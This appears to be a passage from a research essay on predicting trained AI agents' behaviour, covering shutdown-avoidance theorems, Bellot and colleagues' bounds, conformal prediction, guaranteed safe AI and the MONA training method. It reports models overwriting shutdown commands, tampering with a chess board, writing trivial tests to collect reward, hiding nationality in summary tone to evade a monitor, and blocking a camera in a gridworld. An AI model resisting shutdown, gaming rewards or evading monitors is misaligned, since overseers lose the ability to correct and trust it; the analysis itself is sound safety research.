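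Thorstad's deeper complaint is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. The rearranged versions would matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. For example, someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the rearrangements of these values favour robbery. If we add blackmail and murder at even lower values, three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but this person is no more likely to have become a criminal.

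This is a good objection to reading the count as a probability. Thorstad's own view, that a superintelligent agent would reliably learn to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, is less secure. It is a substantive assumption about training, and an agent could know what people consider right without wanting to do it. Part of the evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, now an old model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do while pursuing a goal.

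### What assumptions about training add

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by considering only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

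Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent never visited the states it can reach from here during training, so swapping their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the training behaviour. The earlier argument about swaps therefore still applies. If there are n states that the agent could reach and keep returning to, and it is patient enough, then at least n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. For n = 99, this gives the 99% from the toy case.

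The agent's patience is represented by the *discount factor*, the fraction by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. A state counts towards n if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps, so a more patient agent generally has more alternatives to shutdown.

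This result predicts what trained agents will do in situations they haven't met, which the earlier theorem couldn't do. For this, Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that training gives the agent a goal at all, and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. They also assume that rewards are never negative, because an agent facing only penalties might prefer to shut down. They list these as simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

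The result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent's goal is picked at random from those compatible with its training. This rules out the possibility that training favours some compatible goals over others, such as goals that treat similar situations similarly. The theorem also treats the new shutdown state as unlike anything in training, so its prediction would be the same even if the agent had accepted a thousand practice shutdowns elsewhere. Training therefore determines which goals are compatible, but the theorem still predicts the agent's choice about shutdown by counting possibilities and weighting them equally.

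### Whether recent misbehaviour confirms the theorems

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another experiment, agents playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told they couldn't win by normal play.

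Bostrom deserves some credit. His 2012 paper appeared long before anyone could run such tests, and it would lead us to expect behaviour like an agent resisting shutdown while it has work to finish.

It is harder to credit the theorems with predicting the misbehaviour. They describe the share of possible goals that favour some action, for agents that meet certain conditions, and nobody has shown that language models meet them. If we apply the toy count anyway, about 99 models in 100 should resist shutdown, whoever built them. In fact they resisted only sometimes, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the rate differed between developers' models, which it takes as a sign that particular training choices are responsible. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorems, because they allow any individual model to behave in any way, but a finding that no model ever resisted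 would not have contradicted them either.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers the stronger claim that difficulty in shutting down AI systems will be catastrophic. It finds that, to support this claim, the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions and the argument from experiments needs substantially more evidence.

Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A model might disable a shutdown command because it has worked out that it can't finish its task if it is off, or because training rewarded finishing tasks so heavily that it ignores interruptions. Experimenters could tell the model that another system will finish the task just as well. A model that was resisting only to get the task done would then have no reason to resist, but a trained habit of ignoring interruptions would probably persist.

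## How much each added assumption narrows a prediction

Krakovna and Kramar used an agent's behaviour in training to narrow down its possible goals, but then had to assume that its actual goal was picked at random from those left. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, don't make this assumption. They ask what an observer can conclude about an agent's choice in a new environment if the agent may hold any beliefs that fit its past behaviour. As in partial identification, the answer is a range, which further assumptions about the agent can narrow.

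### Different beliefs behind the same behaviour

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and hidden random factors. No variable can depend on itself, even indirectly. Unlike a causal influence diagram, a structural causal model includes the rules and probabilities, so we can use it to calculate the effect of an intervention, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. To do this, we replace the variable's rule with that value and recalculate the other variables.

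Bellot and colleagues use one such model for the real world and another for the agent's beliefs about it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, drug 0 and drug 1, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. Hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers on drug 0? | Recovers on drug 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
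| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Suppose the AI has learned exactly how often each drug works at each blood pressure level. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take another medicine, which puts their blood pressure at level 1. Which drug will the AI choose?

Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have, and both reproduce the table. In the first, once everyone is at level 1, drug 1 cures 80% of patients and drug 0 cures 20%. In the second, drug 1 cures 40% and drug 0 cures 80%. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1. An AI with either model would prefer drug 1 in training, but for the new patients it would choose drug 1 if it had the first model and drug 0 if it had the second.

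*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests, whose results may fit several hypotheses about how a model behaves outside the tests.

### When an observer can rule out a choice

To narrow the prediction, Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment, though not necessarily in other environments.

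The *preference gap* between two choices is the expected utility of one minus that of the other, according to the agent's own model of the new environment. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the gap is between −1 and 1. An observer can't see the gap, but can work out its lowest possible value across all models that fit the evidence. If the lowest possible value of drug 1's expected utility minus drug 0's is above zero, the agent won't choose drug 0. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a situation if an observer can rule out at least one choice this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all choices but one. With only two options, the terms mean the same thing.

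In the medical example, types 1 and 4 are already at level 1, so the extra medicine changes nothing for them. They make up 40% of patients. Drug 1 cures both types and drug 0 cures one of them. The agent could believe anything about the other 60%. So in its model, drug 1 cures between 40% and 100% of all patients, and drug 0 cures between 20% and 80%. Drug 1's advantage is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and drug 0's is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so we can't rule out either drug.

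The arithmetic is the same as for the missing test logs, with the patients nobody saw at level 1 in place of the unlogged runs. Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions, because some possible model always reaches them. For example, the second model above reaches −0.4.

### What different assumptions buy

Bellot and colleagues also calculate bounds for the same example under other assumptions:

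| What we assume about the agent | Drug 1's advantage is at least | Drug 0's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal has no known link to measured recovery | −1 | −1 |
| It counts at least 90% of measured recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its goal is measured recovery, and it is approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Its goal is measured recovery, and it is exactly grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
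| The same, with known confounding structure | Higher than −0.4 | Higher than −0.8 |

The first two rows allow for an agent that formed its own idea of health during training. If we know nothing about how that idea relates to the recoveries we measure, the agent's past results don't limit its preferences at all. 40% of patients are at level 1 and recover on drug 1, so with the 90% link the agent must count at least 36% of patients as successes. That gives 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. A link of 100% would raise this only to −0.6, because the agent might also count some patients who haven't recovered as successes.

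For approximate grounding, the agent's probability for any event in training may be off by up to 0.1. The figures in the table come from a random sample of such beliefs, so they may miss the worst case, which we can calculate by hand. The exact bound of −0.4 is the share of patients who are at level 1 and recover on drug 1 (0.4), plus the share who are at level 1 and don't recover on drug 0 (0.2), minus 1. If the agent underestimates both shares by 0.1, the bound falls to −0.6. The same method gives −0.9 for drug 0.

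The 90% link relaxes the assumption about the agent's goal and keeps its beliefs exact, while approximate grounding does the opposite. Neither assumption implies the other, so not every row of the table assumes more than the one above it. Approximate grounding gives the better bound for drug 1, and the 90% link gives the better one for drug 0. Exact grounding with a known goal implies both assumptions, so its bounds are at least as good as those from either one alone.

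The last row concerns *confounding*, which occurs when a hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who are already at level 1 may then respond differently from patients brought to level 1 by a medicine. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds improve if some recorded fact about the patients accounts for all the confounding. They give no numbers because the example doesn't include such a fact.

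An extreme assumption of this kind is that the agent believes there is no confounding. It then expects everyone at level 1 to respond as types 1 and 4 do, with drug 1 curing 100% of patients and drug 0 curing 50%. The gap is exactly 0.5, so the agent chooses drug 1. Unlike any of the numerical bounds in the table, this assumption determines the choice. But we can't tell from the training data whether the agent believes there is no confounding, because the two models that Bellot and colleagues construct both involve confounding and both fit the data perfectly.

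### Better coverage instead of stronger assumptions

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the 60% of patients whom nobody saw at level 1. Suppose that in some other case the new condition made up a share p of training, and that in this condition one choice succeeded 80% of the time and the other 50%. If the whole population is now in the new condition, a grounded agent must believe that the better choice succeeds at least 0.8p of the time, and that the worse one succeeds at most 0.5p + (1 − p) of the time. The better choice's advantage is therefore at least

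0.8p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.3p − 1.

| Share of training in the new condition | Lower bound on the advantage |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.48 |
| 70% | −0.09 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Once p exceeds about 77%, we can rule out the worse choice without assuming anything about confounding, because the data leave too few unseen cases for the agent's beliefs about them to matter. If the agent is imperfectly rational and reliably notices only advantages above 0.1, the bound must exceed 0.1 instead of zero, which requires p above 85%.

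If the two choices succeed at rates a and b, the condition's share of training has to exceed 1/(1 + a − b). Even if one choice always succeeds and the other always fails, the threshold is one half. So an observer who relies on grounding alone cannot rule out a choice in a condition that made up less than half of training, however much data there is. The situations that worry people most in AI safety are usually rare in training or missing from it.

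Experiments can raise the share. Suppose the new environment fixes two variables, and each independently had its new value in 80% of training cases. Both had their new values in only 64% of cases, so with the same success rates the bound is −0.17. If the agent has also learned the effects of its choices in an environment where experimenters fixed one of the variables, the relevant share is 80% and the bound is 0.04, assuming the same success rates there. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments of this kind never makes the bounds worse.

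*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied worst-case bounds to proposed changes to agents already running. It found that 7,200 existing records were not enough to settle either of two decisions, but new runs aimed at the gaps in those records were enough to settle both.

### When nobody knows what will change

So far we have assumed that we know exactly how the new environment differs from training. Theorem 3 of Bellot and colleagues covers an agent that has learned that something about blood pressure will change, but not what. Its past behaviour then doesn't narrow our prediction of its choice at all, and the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

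Training shows each patient at only one level of blood pressure, so the agent may believe that at the other level, every patient would recover on drug 1 and nobody would recover on drug 0. If it also believes that the change will move every patient to the other level, it expects drug 1 to cure everyone and drug 0 to cure no one. The same beliefs with the drugs swapped fit the training data equally well. When the extra medicine put everyone at level 1, 40% of patients were already there, and the agent's knowledge of those patients limited what it could believe.

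The theorem shows that ruling out these beliefs requires an assumption about the agent or some information about the change. The beliefs would be strange, and the theorem doesn't show that any real agent has them.

Even partial information about the new patients can narrow the prediction. Suppose the hospital moves the AI to a population of older patients, and everyone, including the AI, knows that 90% of them are at level 1. For patients at that level, Bellot and colleagues find that drug 1's advantage is at least −0.55, while drug 0's could be as low as −1. As the share approaches 100%, these bounds approach the earlier −0.4 and −0.8. The formula for this case doesn't always give the tightest possible bounds, so an agent may be more predictable than it suggests.

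### Whether the agent thinks it is being fair

By one definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Theorem 5 of Bellot and colleagues shows that an observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether the agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

Suppose a decision turns out well for 60% of the people in one group. The agent may believe that if those people had belonged to the other group, it would have turned out well for all of them, or for none. The difference it perceives could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the percentage, this range includes zero and is one unit wide, so we can't conclude either that the agent believes it is being unfair or that it believes it is being nearly fair. Better coverage doesn't help, because nobody observes the same person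 as a member of both groups.

An appendix considers a different definition, based on the direct effect of group membership with everything else held fixed. Bellot and colleagues say that behaviour does constrain this effect, but their range for it always includes zero too, so behaviour can't establish that an agent perceives direct discrimination either.

Behaviour reveals more about harm. Say that drug 0 harms a patient, compared with drug 1, if the patient would have recovered on drug 1 but doesn't on drug 0. In training, drug 1 cures 60% of patients and drug 0 cures 40%, so this must be true of at least 20% of them and can be true of at most 60%. A grounded agent must believe that too. (These figures use the standard bounds on how far two events overlap. The formula printed in the paper seems to contain a slip, since it puts the harm at 100% when both drugs cure everyone.)

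### What the predictions still rest on

On a conference poster, Bellot and colleagues say their approach introduces no assumptions beyond the agent being "competent". Competence here has to include having accurate beliefs about training and consistently pursuing a goal that the observer can measure. The paper also states the assumptions that no variable feeds back on itself, that the observer has unlimited data in which the agent tried every option, and that the agent doesn't follow rules that override expected utility, such as a trained refusal to do anything harmful.

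People can test some of this. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, check an agent's beliefs about one transition at a time, using bets like those in the world-model theorem. If each bet covers n tries, the agent's failure rate on the bets is at most δ and the true probability is p, its implied estimate of p is wrong by at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 9 and p = 0.5, that is 0.05 for a flawless agent and about 0.09 for one with δ = 0.1. The agent needs to be good only at bets about that transition, which is a far easier requirement to meet than competence at every goal. But the tester must already know the true probability to compare the agent's choices with it. The check can therefore support the claim that an agent is grounded in a familiar environment, but not a claim about what the agent expects in a new one.

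Recent results are mixed on whether language models act on stable beliefs at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single number, representing a model's belief about a case, could reproduce its answers to many different prompts about that case. It concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting the behaviour of highly capable models, at least in simple decision problems. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) looked at medical diagnosis and found that the probabilities models stated often failed to capture all the information behind their choices, though these failures were small for the strongest models.

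Acting well on a belief is harder. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they would have by responding optimally to their own beliefs. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), which tested somewhat older models, found that agents recognised more than 98% of risks described in the abstract but passed at most 26% of tests that required them to avoid such risks while doing a task. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of the environment to see what made 23 models misbehave. Strategic features mattered about as much as non-strategic ones, and this didn't change as models became more capable. Anyone applying the bounds to language models should probably use the version for imperfectly rational agents, with a generous margin.

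The observer also has to know something about the agent's goal. As in the poker example, the same choice can fit different goals if the agent's beliefs differ, so *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks models for their probabilities directly. Some kinds of goal are also easier to infer from behaviour than others. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had one small language model play characters with assigned motives and moral outlooks. Classifiers given the characters' actions identified motives such as wealth or speed at least 98% of the time, but picked the correct moral outlook out of nine only 34% of the time.

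### Looking inside the system

Evidence from inside a system could rule out some of the beliefs that its behaviour leaves open. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a small version of this problem by training 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could classify all the training data correctly either by checking that each closing bracket had an earlier opening one to match, or by counting whether there were equal numbers of each. The two rules disagree about a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers in the wrong order.

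All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they followed different rules on the new kind of string. Some looked only at the first bracket, which they had not done on familiar strings. Li and colleagues found that some networks had components whose attention tracked whether brackets were out of order. Networks with these components usually applied the matching rule to the new strings, so the researchers could predict behaviour that they couldn't have predicted from the networks' answers in training.

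The prediction worked even though some of these components suppressed the matching rule. They were a sign of the rule but didn't always help carry it out. Such a sign is good enough when researchers know in advance which rules are possible and can check how reliable the sign is across hundreds of similar networks. Researchers studying a single large model usually don't know the possible rules and don't have similar networks to check.

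An alternative is to find the internal state that drives the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows why this is difficult. In a simple grid world, researchers could often read the relevant information from inside an agent even when it acted badly. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, but editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the agent would be had much less effect. We therefore need evidence that a model acts on a belief found inside it before we can use that belief to narrow a prediction.

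## Where guarantees and training methods get their assumptions

To predict what an agent will do, an observer has to make hard-to-check assumptions about its goals and beliefs. Guarantees and training methods need assumptions too. Critics of assumption-light theory say that it supplies neither guarantees nor training methods, and that anyone who has either one must have relied on a stronger assumption. The four cases below partly support this claim, but their assumptions differ greatly in strength and in whether anyone can check them.

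### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds margins of error to the predictions of any model, with a guarantee on how often the margins are wide enough. Suppose a model predicts how long tasks will take, and we want the true time to fall within the margin for 90% of tasks. We take 99 finished tasks that the model didn't see in training and work out how far off each prediction was. We use the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin for the next task. If that error is 12 minutes and the model predicts 40 minutes, the range is 28 to 52 minutes.

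The guarantee requires the 100 tasks (the 99 old ones and the new one) to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new task's error is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. It is within the margin if it is among the 90 smallest of the 100 errors, which has a 90% chance. Ties can only raise that chance. For n past cases and a target of 1 − α, *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the margin as the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

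This guarantee assumes nothing about the model, which could be a neural network or a person guessing, but a bad model gets a wide margin. Very high targets need a lot of data. With 99 past cases and a target of 99.9%, the rule sets the margin at the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the only safe margin is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. That target needs at least 999 cases, and a failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

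The 90% is also an average over all kinds of task. If nine tasks in ten are routine, and the model's error on every unusual task is larger than on any routine one, the margin will cover nearly all the routine tasks and almost none of the unusual ones. Coverage will still average about 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) warns that whole subgroups of patients could get inaccurate predictions in this way.

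Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that this problem can't be fully fixed without further assumptions. When cases vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each exact kind of case, whatever the distribution, unless its ranges are infinitely long on average. The reason is similar to the one behind the no-free-lunch theorems. Nobody has seen a case exactly like the new one before, so it could behave differently from all its neighbours unless we assume otherwise.

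We can get a guarantee for each of a few groups if we choose the groups in advance and rank each case only against others in its group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this Mondrian conformal prediction. For a 90% guarantee, each group needs at least nine past cases. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes that the standard method still guarantees only an overall average. Researchers are still working on targets between that and a guarantee for every case, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes.

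Distribution shift does more damage because it breaks exchangeability. If half of all tasks are unusual after the model's release, the old margin covers only about 50% of them. Coverage has fallen by 40 percentage points, as much as the share of unusual tasks has risen, which is the largest drop a shift of this size can cause. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a general limit of this kind, so a mild departure from exchangeability reduces coverage only slightly. But developers can't calculate the limit if they don't know how different future tasks will be.

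We can also replace the assumption. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) lets the mix of cases change, provided we know how it has changed and cases of a given kind behave as before. In the example, unusual tasks have gone from 10% to 50% of the total, so we multiply the weight of each unusual past task by five and the weight of each routine one by five-ninths. We then choose a margin that covers 90% of the total weight. Routine tasks make up only half of that weight, so even if the margin covers all of them, it has to grow until it also covers 80% of the unusual tasks.

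Developers can check the new mix of tasks as they come in, but they can't check whether each kind still takes as long as before until they have the results. Agents make this harder because their own actions affect what they encounter next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a version for new inputs that depend on earlier data, but using it requires knowing how they depend on it.

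### Guaranteed safe AI

A conformal guarantee limits how often predictions are wrong, but people worried about AI would rather limit how often its actions do harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

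For a self-driving car, the world model would include the car's other parts, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. The specification might require that the car never hits a pedestrian. The AI itself can be completely opaque, because the proof is about what it does.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were correct but left out the physics that the attackers used.

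Small errors in the model add up over many steps. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If the AI provably meets its specification in the model, it meets it in the real world with probability at least 0.999ⁿ over n steps, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the chance of error per step must be at most about one in 100,000. The verifier can't establish that figure, so someone has to establish it another way.

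Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scale of world models. At one end there is no world model, and a verifier must prove the specification for every possible world. This assumes as little as possible about the environment, and they think it might suit components such as sensors. But a specification about harm is hard to prove this way. A verifier could show that a program never outputs a certain password, whatever happens outside the program, but not that its outputs will never hurt anyone.

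The main criticism of this research is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty. If nobody can predict what a pedestrian will do, the model can allow a set of behaviours, and the car must be safe under each of them. This works, but allowing more behaviours can force the car to drive more slowly. Suppose a pedestrian is six metres from the car's path. If we assume that pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second, the car has two seconds to stop. If we allow 6 metres per second, it has one. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and we ignore reaction time, its maximum safe speed falls from about 58 km/h to about 29 km/h.

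Their second reply is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to model only what its own plan depends on, while the verifier needs to model every way harm could occur. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That's true, and it is an advantage because people can look for situations in which a written assumption fails, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to hold.

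The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2025 ARIA invited bids for the programme's machine learning work, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025), but then cancelled that work. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that the selection would probably have ended with no successful team. He also thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable, because he expected AI to gain many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway.

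The programme is still running in 2026, under Nora Ammann. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now focuses on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity. The stated reason for the change was rapid progress in AI, so the change isn't evidence that the approach failed. But software is among the easier things to model exactly, so success there would be little evidence that anyone can model people or economies well enough.

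### Getting a world model from the agent

Richens and colleagues suggest that people might use their theorem to extract an accurate world model from a capable agent if they can't write one themselves. They cite the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues among those that need such a model.

The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. The proof recovers each transition probability p from the agent's bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30% of the time. For different values of k, we ask the agent to bet on whether this will happen at most k times in ten tries or more than k, and its first move reveals its choice.

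| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Flawless agent bets on | Agent with δ = 0.5 bets on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k | Either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k | At most k |

The flawless agent switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 3/10. The other agent may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. (These bets have a depth of 21, for which the theorem's general bound allows an error of about 0.2.)

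The competence assumption is strong because it requires competence at every goal, even though it allows any architecture and a high failure rate. A goal can combine any number of alternative sequences of events, so 1,000 possible sequences give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ goals. The proof needs only a few of these, and Cifuentes showed that goals with two alternatives are enough.

But some of those simpler goals are very odd. In one of them, with p = 0.3, the agent must choose between 100 misses in a row and 30 hits in a row. The first has about one chance in 3 quadrillion and the second about one in 5 quadrillion. A flawless agent must choose the first, but it could never learn this by trying both and comparing how often they succeed. Cifuentes points out that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic for such bets, because it can act at random after its first move. An agent could be very capable in ordinary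 ways without this skill.

Richens and colleagues argue that assuming competence is more defensible than assuming a world model, because people can measure competence. But measuring it on these bets makes the theorem unnecessary, because each run of the ten-try bet includes ten tries of the action, and anyone watching could estimate p by counting. The extraction procedure is useful only if we have grounds to trust the agent on bets that nobody has run, which means trusting it to generalise.

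The recovered model may also lack the information a safety verifier most needs. Suppose an action causes a disaster one time in 1,000. In 50 tries there is a 95% chance of no disaster, so even a flawless agent bets that none will happen, and the extracted model assigns disasters a probability of zero. Under the theorem's bound, goals need a depth of about 8,000 to guarantee an error of no more than half the true probability. An agent can also be competent at every goal without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other, which a verifier might need to know to predict the effect of an intervention.

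The paper's experiment is weaker support than it may seem, because its agents were built to learn an explicit world model, from between 500 and 10,000 random moves, and plan with it. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, and at a goal depth of 50 its average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. This shows that extraction can work, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

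*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that agents work in, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. The theorem does show this for agents that meet its conditions, but it also implies that such agents will have learned a model however their developers trained them. It therefore doesn't show that anyone needs to build one separately.

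### MONA

The other charge was that general theory doesn't produce designs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method developed at Google DeepMind and closely connected with causal influence diagrams. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent does something early that lets it collect undeserved reward later.

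Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward over a whole task. MONA trains each step only on the reward for that step. To stop the agent from being shortsighted, an overseer judges how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and this approval is part of the step's reward. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as useful.

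In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple, and another for code that passed. Here are some made-up rewards:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they earn a higher total reward. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.9 either way, so training favours neither trivial nor thorough tests unless the overseer rates one kind higher. If the overseer mistakenly gives trivial tests an extra 0.05 for neatness, MONA will train the agent to write them.

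In the experiment, which used ten training runs for each method, agents given ordinary training wrote trivial tests. Their code scored well on these tests and badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA's agents got less reward in training but wrote better code, although both methods used the same rewards for each step.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The correct answer in the data always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and an "extremely low margin" for an English one. The monitor's penalties stayed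 below 0.002 out of 1. MONA's agents scored close to the best possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect their scores.

Both experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and had only two steps. A third used a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the task after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The point for the second box offset the penalty for up to 100 extra moves, so an agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera, while MONA's agent did not.

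### What the diagram contributed to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, at any given step, a MONA agent has no incentive to control its later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. The proof is short because later rewards don't count towards what the MONA agent is maximising. It applies equally whether the agent is a language model or a table of values in a gridworld. The diagram also shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

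The idea probably had other sources besides the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues note that Paul Christiano proposed training agents on approval in 2014. But they also describe Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, as a special case of MONA. So causal analysis had already led to one version of the design.

The proof leaves open where the approval comes from, which turned out to be crucial. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the score of that decision served as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model detected it.

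The theorem still held here, since the agent had no incentive to influence its own later decisions, but the agent did have an incentive to influence the frozen model's decision. Drawing that decision as a separate node shows a path from the summary, through the decision, to the approval. Drawing the whole procedure as a single approval node hides this path and makes the diagram look just like MONA's. MONA avoids this problem by assuming that approval depends on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. Designers can check this assumption fairly well because they build the approval process.

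The quality of the overseer's judgement is harder to check. In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that they already knew behaved well. When they added noise to the approval, the fully myopic agent did the task less reliably, and restoring good performance required a longer planning horizon. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that just looks up the expected answers. It removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so an agent that had picked up a harmful goal elsewhere could still plan several steps ahead to achieve it.

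MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that expert players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected this to change as AI became more capable.

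### Keeping the framework and replacing the assumptions

These cases suggest that researchers can keep a general framework, such as ranking errors or drawing diagrams, and add stronger assumptions about a particular system. They can then check those assumptions and replace any that fail. When exchangeability fails, for example, they can reweight the data and rank the errors as before.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a driving system with monitors that check, while it runs, whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over. The backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions, and a more limited specification, so there is still a guarantee, but a weaker one. For instance, it might cover only stopping safely, not reaching the destination.

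Monitoring can work quickly when failures are visible and harmless. In the task-time example, we could raise an alarm if at least 6 of the last 20 times fall outside their margins. A given set of 20 tasks has about a 1% chance of triggering the alarm if coverage is really 90%, and about a 98% chance if coverage has dropped to 50%. Monitoring is little help if a single failure would be catastrophic, or if results take years to arrive. It is also unreliable with an AI that can tell when people are testing it and behaves differently when they aren't.

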